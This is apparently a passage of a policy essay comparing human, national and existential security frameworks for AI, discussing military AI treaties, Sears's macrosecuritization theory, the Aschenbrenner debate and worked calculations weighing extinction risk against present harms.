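Denise Garcia, a political scientist, wants to restrain military competition in AI. According to Northeastern University's summary of her book *The AI Military Race* (2023), she argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons in the name of "humanity's security". The phrase is close to human security but covers all of humanity, including future generations.

According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, Garcia objects mainly to letting an algorithm decide whom to target and kill. She doesn't condemn every military use of AI. She draws hope from earlier agreements on chemical weapons, the ozone layer and outer space. She thinks such cooperation needs authoritative knowledge, precautionary rules, communities of experts, campaign networks and a sense of urgency.

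These precedents show that rivals can make binding agreements about dangerous technology, which is good evidence against the claim that a race is inevitable. Verification may be harder for AI, however. Inspectors can count chemical shells, but the difference between a drone that needs a soldier's permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a software setting. Garcia's experts and campaigners can write a rule against drones that fire without permission, but governments still have to let somebody check the software.

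### Military AI as a danger to the state

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are also suspicious of military AI, but for reasons that someone who cares only about military strength could accept. They agree that the United States should protect its defences, and argue that hurried adoption of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) weakens those defences. Adversaries can exploit the models' security flaws, and unreliable outputs can lead commanders into deadly mistakes.

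Khlaaf and Myers West's central concept is the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody must act. They take it from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civil nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the routine risks people already accept. Engineers could estimate whether a reactor met the limit, but in a democracy the choice of limit belonged to the public and its representatives. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organizations now make that choice themselves, and use the supposed race with China to justify lower standards.

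Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On a societal scale, one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day each. On an individual scale, the one person's year is worse, because each further day of disability counts for more than the one before. Starr thought that armies and autocracies relied too much on the societal scale, while democracies mixed the two. Khlaaf and Myers West come closest to human security with this distinction, since an individual scale prevents planners from using a good average to hide severe harm to one person.

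Critics of state-centred and military accounts go too far when they treat the military emphasis of American AI policy as a sign of autocratic values, since democracies at war also accept risks to a few people for the sake of many. Their demand for proper testing is stronger. The June 2026 memorandum, as quoted by Klare, partly meets it by requiring "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of military systems. But testing can only establish how often a system fails, and somebody still has to decide how much failure is acceptable.

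### What UNDP has done with its own idea

UNDP has applied human security to digital technology, though AI has not always been the main subject. *New threats to human security in the anthropocene* (2022), a UNDP report, has a chapter on threats from digital technology. The report also found that people's sense of safety was low in almost every country, including the richest.

Three years later UNDP devoted its main annual report, the *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), to AI. The report is organized around people's choices, and IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* lists its three areas for action: an economy in which people work with AI rather than compete against it, human agency at every stage from design to use, and modern education and health systems. This is the language of human development, the idea from which human security grew.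 The two overlap, but human development emphasizes widening people's choices, while human security emphasizes protecting them from loss. For example, an AI tutor in a village school widens the pupils' choices, but it also creates a security risk if somebody could sell their records.

### Does "security" bring military logic with it?

Scholars of securitization object that campaigners who call biased software a security threat may invite the secrecy, exceptional powers and defence officials they wanted to keep out. Roff cites earlier critics who found that governments had put violence ahead of poverty in their work on human security, and that even responses to health crises seemed to follow national interests. Britain may be another example. When "security" replaced "safety" in the institute's name, bias was dropped from its remit and ministers stressed its links with defence.

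Defenders of the human security frame can reply that resolution 66/290 rules out force, and that a problem can be urgent without requiring soldiers. A health minister, for example, can treat faulty triage software as urgent and send inspectors. This reply works for harms with an ordinary remedy but less well for disinformation, where a government that claims to be protecting people's security could easily end up censoring them.

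The British case also counts against the objection in one respect. Ministers moved bias out of a security body and into ordinary policy, as many critics of securitization recommend, but Birtwistle worried that nobody would then deal with it. Keeping an issue out of security policy helps people only if some other office has the money and authority to act.

### A complement or an alternative?

A more basic difficulty is that human security can hardly be an alternative to the state-centred frame if it complements state security. The UN's own definition, in Resolution 66/290, leaves state security in place, and Roff likewise calls human security "complementary" to it.

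National security and human security support the same policies much of the time, such as defending hospitals against cyberattacks. They conflict when protecting people would disadvantage the state. Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to find a flaw in software that runs both a rival's military network and thousands of hospitals at home. The agency can tell the manufacturer, who will fix the flaw, or keep it secret and use it to spy. There is a national security case for secrecy, and the spying may even save lives later. Under human security, the agency would need a very strong reason to leave patients exposed.

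Human security therefore offers different priorities for the same institutions. The same agency can serve human security or national security, and the difference is in how it handles the flaw. Advocates who promise to replace national security go further than the UN's definition allows. Those who promise only to add to it don't tell the agency which to put first when the two conflict.

### When the state is the threat

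Surveillance is the hardest case. Klare reports that in contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. The dispute went to federal court.

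The White House has since pledged that its security agencies will never use AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people". The pledge doesn't cover foreigners, or surveillance that is legal now or might become legal later. The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that soldiers depend on. That is sensible for a unit under fire, but it removes one of the few outside checks on misuse.

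A company is a poor guardian of people's rights. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a firm can drop its conditions when a contract is large enough. Courts and legislatures have a better claim to that role, but they can't restrain what they don't know about. This gives some weight to a narrower complaint in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked Trump to publish the confidential framework the government uses to review frontier models.

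People outside their own country have still less protection. Roff describes aid agencies that collect refugees' fingerprints and other biometric data to prevent fraud, and share the data with other organizations. One refugee from Myanmar said, "I don't know what this is for", but complied because the UN refugee agency wanted it. Corrigan notes that face recognition can reunite families in a camp but can also help a hostile government find members of a persecuted group. Refugees can't freely refuse when their food and shelter depend on consent. An aid agency could address part of this problem without waiting for any government, by giving people who refuse the scan another way to collect their rations.

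## Protecting individuals or protecting humanity as a whole

An aid agency that lets refugees refuse a scan protects particular people. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in 2023, wanted a framework for dangers that could kill everyone, which he called existential security. Like human security, it is an alternative to the state-centred frame, but it aims to protect the species. Denise Garcia's "humanity's security" is a similar idea.

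### Sears's comparison

Sears set out the idea in a 2020 article. According to the abstracts collected in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, he was concerned with threats that people create and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. *Nathan Sears*, a 2023 tribute, gives the examples of nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work).

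He compared existing security frameworks by what they protect, which threats they prioritize, the scale at which they work and the means they use. The table below uses the same four criteria and the UN's version of human security.

| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | The state | Each person | Humankind |
| Against | Other states and armed groups | Threats to survival, livelihood and dignity | Man-made threats to civilization or the species |
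| Scale | One country | People's daily lives | The whole world |
| Means | Armed force, deterrence, the balance of power | Protection and empowerment, mainly by people's own governments | Extraordinary joint action, above all by the great powers |

Sears concluded that both older frameworks have "serious limitations" for threats of this kind, and that national security could make the threats worse. A government that fears a rival will build weapons that endanger everyone. Human security fits these threats poorly because none of UNDP's seven headings covers the end of civilization. Resolution 66/290 also makes each government responsible for its own citizens, so no one is responsible for humanity as a whole.

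This is a good reason to add to human security, but a weaker reason to replace it. Extinction would kill each person, so freedom from fear already covers it. Jonathan Granoff (2022), president of the Global Security Institute, treats human survival as part of human security. He warns that humanity is making itself an endangered species and calls human security the framework needed to change course.

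### Who would act for humanity?

Sears accepted that no world body has the authority to act for humanity, so he thought humanity's safety depended on the great powers. In another paper, he counted a state as a great power only if it could threaten humanity's existence through nuclear war, climate change or AI. Only China, Russia and the United States qualified. Existential security would therefore depend on the three governments most able to destroy humanity. That may be realistic, but it gives people in countries such as Kenya or Peru very little say.

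In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security to a field that had mostly taken the word for granted, but they question three steps in his argument.

They first object to treating humanity as a single thing. People who spoke for humanity in the past often excluded some humans, classing them with nature as "savages". The word also hides that some people produce extreme risks while others are more exposed to them.

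Hobson and Corry's next objection concerns the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border. A risk is a condition that makes future harm possible. Such conditions are everywhere, so a policy of removing them has no obvious stopping point. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet.

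Sears held that the logic of security stays the same whatever is being protected. Hobson and Corry doubt this because that logic developed around sovereign states, their enemies and their emergency powers. Applying it to the whole planet may carry over the same ways of thinking. They fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite" working through the existing international hierarchy.

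They are right to ask who would hold the power, but their argument doesn't make the danger less real or show that inaction would be fairer. A pathogen that killed everyone would also kill the people whom earlier talk of humanity excluded. Their criticism applies mostly to the remedy. It would be partly answered by a treaty that gave a vote to countries without AI companies and required the evidence behind its rules to be published. Somebody would still have to estimate the danger, and the people who did so would gain influence over the response, as with Clark Miller's expert agencies.

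### When national security wins

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. Buzan and Waever developed the concept in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) because their theory of securitization had dealt mainly with states and similar groups. The larger object can be all humanity, or it can be the "free world" or socialism, as in the Cold War, when each side treated the other as the danger.

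In his 2023 dissertation, Sears asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with standing warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. In Sears's account, a narrative about humanity's survival competes with one about the nation's survival in each case. If the great powers come to share the first, they can agree on joint action. If each fears the others more than the common danger, they compete instead. The outcome depends on how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe.

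Nuclear weapons fit this well. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) by its author, recounts that leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, institutions had grown up around the weapons. The summary adds its own explanation for why the weapons have persisted. Nuclear deterrence seems to make major war rarer but far worse, so each generation enjoys the benefit and passes much of the risk to the next.

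Biological weapons fit this pattern less neatly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states first gave up their programmes for national security reasons and only then negotiated the convention. The United States, for instance, wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. National self-interest helped produce one of the better outcomes in this history. It is also hard to tell whether nationalist language caused the failure to cooperate in Sears's cases, since a bitter rivalry could have produced both.

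### The argument over Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made the best-known recent case for the national approach in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. He wanted the US government to run its development as a single guarded effort, which he called "the Project", because otherwise China might steal the results.

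He argued for speed partly on safety grounds. With a lead of one or two years, rather than a month or two, American developers could stop for six months at the most dangerous stage and still be ahead. They would use that time to make sure that the system did what people intended, a problem known as alignment. He was also confident that researchers could solve alignment within months.

Gideon Futerman, who writes on existential risk, used Sears's work to criticize Aschenbrenner's essay that summer. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Word counts prove little, but Futerman also noticed that the scenario Aschenbrenner feared most was theft by China or another adversary just before superintelligence. Sears would have wanted the essay to treat the technology itself as the enemy, rather than another country. Futerman thought such an essay could help start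 the race it described.

He also doubted that the United States would ever use its lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and American officials later worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist. And if China believed that superintelligence would cancel out its nuclear deterrent, it would have a motive to strike first. Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause in AI development in a few words.

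One reader who replied to Futerman agreed that Aschenbrenner had not shown his approach to be inevitable, but still thought it more likely to be the best course. Another said Futerman had overlooked Aschenbrenner's confidence about alignment. That confidence matters because a lead can improve safety if alignment takes months to solve, but a two-year lead helps little if it takes decades.

Another reader pointed out a circular step in Futerman's argument. Futerman had written that national framing was dangerous "definitionally" because it led to macrosecuritization failure. But Sears's definition of failure already includes not dealing with the danger, so the definition can't show what causes the failure. Futerman admitted that he had worded this badly and that the concept was slippery.

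The hardest objection to answer came from a reader who thought that, with Trump likely to return to office, national security officials were perhaps the only people who could persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously. Futerman answered that a race would still be unsafe even if a humanity-wide approach was unlikely to succeed. Technical standards, model testing and legal duties on developers could all go ahead as ordinary policy.

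American policy has since moved towards Aschenbrenner's language. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in its 2024 report. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris about "hostile foreign adversaries" and describes how thoroughly the big AI companies repeated this theme in their advice to the government. Sears's theory would predict Trump's refusal in October 2026 to work with China on AI safety. But under the accord of September 2026, private companies still build the models and arrange the checks on them, so Washington has taken up the rivalry with China without creating the government-run Project.

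However, national security reasoning need not lead to a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats AI as a national security matter, but proposes that states hold back each other's most destabilizing projects by threatening espionage and sabotage, which it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". This is a form of restraint, though a misjudged act of sabotage could start the war Futerman feared.

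### Threat talk and risk talk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how widely these ways of speaking had spread in the United States. They chose 25 "speech acts", meaning public texts by people or bodies with the authority to shape debate. The texts came from government agencies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization", and recorded which codes occurred together.

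They found two ways of treating AI as a security matter. Threat-based texts name an enemy, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. Risk-based texts describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precaution and oversight. Two of the 25 texts did neither and treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

The contrast is clearest between two documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of all codings and "militarization" 1.6 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "regulation" made up 3.3 per cent and "militarization" 10.7 per cent, and the report referred to China 696 times.

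Most of the scientific texts put humanity first, but they too vary between threat-based and risk-based framing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as threat-based. They classify statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety as risk-based because these also mention catastrophe but call for research and international governance. Aschenbrenner's essay is threat-based and puts the nation first.

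They conclude that governments should manage AI risks through conventional policy as far as possible, and that the choice between nation and humanity matters less than how a government describes the danger and what it then does. The second point is persuasive, and the history of biological weapons supports it. The coding supports it less well, because it records words, not the effects of policies. A defence commission will write about the military and an executive order about rules, whatever their writers believe. With 25 texts, all American, the study also can't separate the influence of an institution's job from that of the president in office, as its authors partly concede, or show how officials in Beijing or Brussels talk.

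### Extinction in secure years

King and Murray measure human security as the number of years a person can expect to live above every threshold of deprivation. This measure can be used to compare extinction with more familiar harms. Suppose people would otherwise each have 50 such years. A one-off 1 per cent chance that everyone dies now would reduce that figure by an average of half a year per person. Faulty AI systems in hiring and welfare would cause the same average loss if they were certain to push 10 per cent of people into poverty for five years.

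| | Chance | Share of people affected | Secure years each would lose | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 1% | 100% | 50 | 0.5 years |
| Faulty AI systems | 100% | 10% | 5 | 0.5 years |

The two cause the same loss of secure years. A person-centred measure can therefore give extinction heavy weight, which answers part of Sears's complaint. If the 1 per cent chance recurred at the start of every year, the loss would be much larger, and the average person would have about 39 secure years instead of 50.

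The totals are equal, but the losses are distributed very differently. In the first case, everyone has the same small chance of losing everything. In the second, nine people in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses five years, which may include a home or a career.

The measure also has the ugly consequence that a planner who followed it would treat human extinction as mainly a problem for the rich. Where people can expect only ten secure years, the same 1 per cent chance of extinction reduces that expectation by 0.1 years each, and somebody who expects to spend the rest of life in poverty loses nothing.

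The loss from the extinction risk would be far larger if the measure included people not yet born. Suppose that humanity would otherwise continue for twenty more generations of the same size, with 50 secure years for each person. Including them adds 10 years to the loss per person alive today (20 × 0.5). The total becomes 10.5 years, or 21 times the loss from the faulty systems, provided those systems do no lasting damage.

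In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) puts this loss of future generations near the centre of his version of the framework, which he applies to nuclear weapons. He notes that the weight it deserves depends on one's ethics. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being will accept the multiplication, but someone who cares most about the average quality of life, or about the worst-off, has less reason to and may want to fix the welfare system first.

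### Where the two frames agree and where they conflict

Many of the same measures protect both individuals and humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes developers limit what their models can do in biology and tightens the screening of DNA orders. This protects a family from a local outbreak and the species from a far worse one. Better protection against the theft of advanced models also helps both, even if the government's only motive is to keep the models from China.

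The most common dispute is over whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such speculation harms efforts to regulate present problems, such as the power of large technology companies. Their criticism of the papers is useful, but they ran their search in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where much of this debate takes place. A review of academic papers also can't establish that concern about extinction takes staff or money away from other problems. Their example of legislation framed around catastrophe, California's failed bill SB 1047, would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, two measures that people worried about present harms often ask for.

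Surveillance divides the frames more deeply. Suppose a government could remove a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction by watching everyone's use of computers, but this left 10 per cent of people without political freedom. If the surveillance lasted five years, the secure years lost would equal those saved. If it lasted all 50 years, people would lose an average of 5 secure years each, ten times what they gained. Once future generations count, even permanent surveillance can look worthwhile, which is the kind of reasoning that worries Hobson and Corry. Supporters of human security would object whatever the calculation showed, because they regard political freedom as something each person is entitled to.

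Human security and existential security also conflict over the pace of AI development, where human security could justify the greater risk. By King and Murray's measure, a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be worth accepting if faster development brought medicines that gave everyone alive an extra secure year on average. Existential security would justify waiting, but the delay would harm people who are ill now.

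The frames differ even on how much life after a catastrophe matters. Lewis-Jones writes that existential security dismisses the value of futures in which advanced civilization has collapsed. Under human security, the survivors would have the strongest claim to help, beginning with food, clean water and safety from armed gangs. A government that took that claim seriously would spend some money on seed stores and hand pumps as well as on preventing the disaster.
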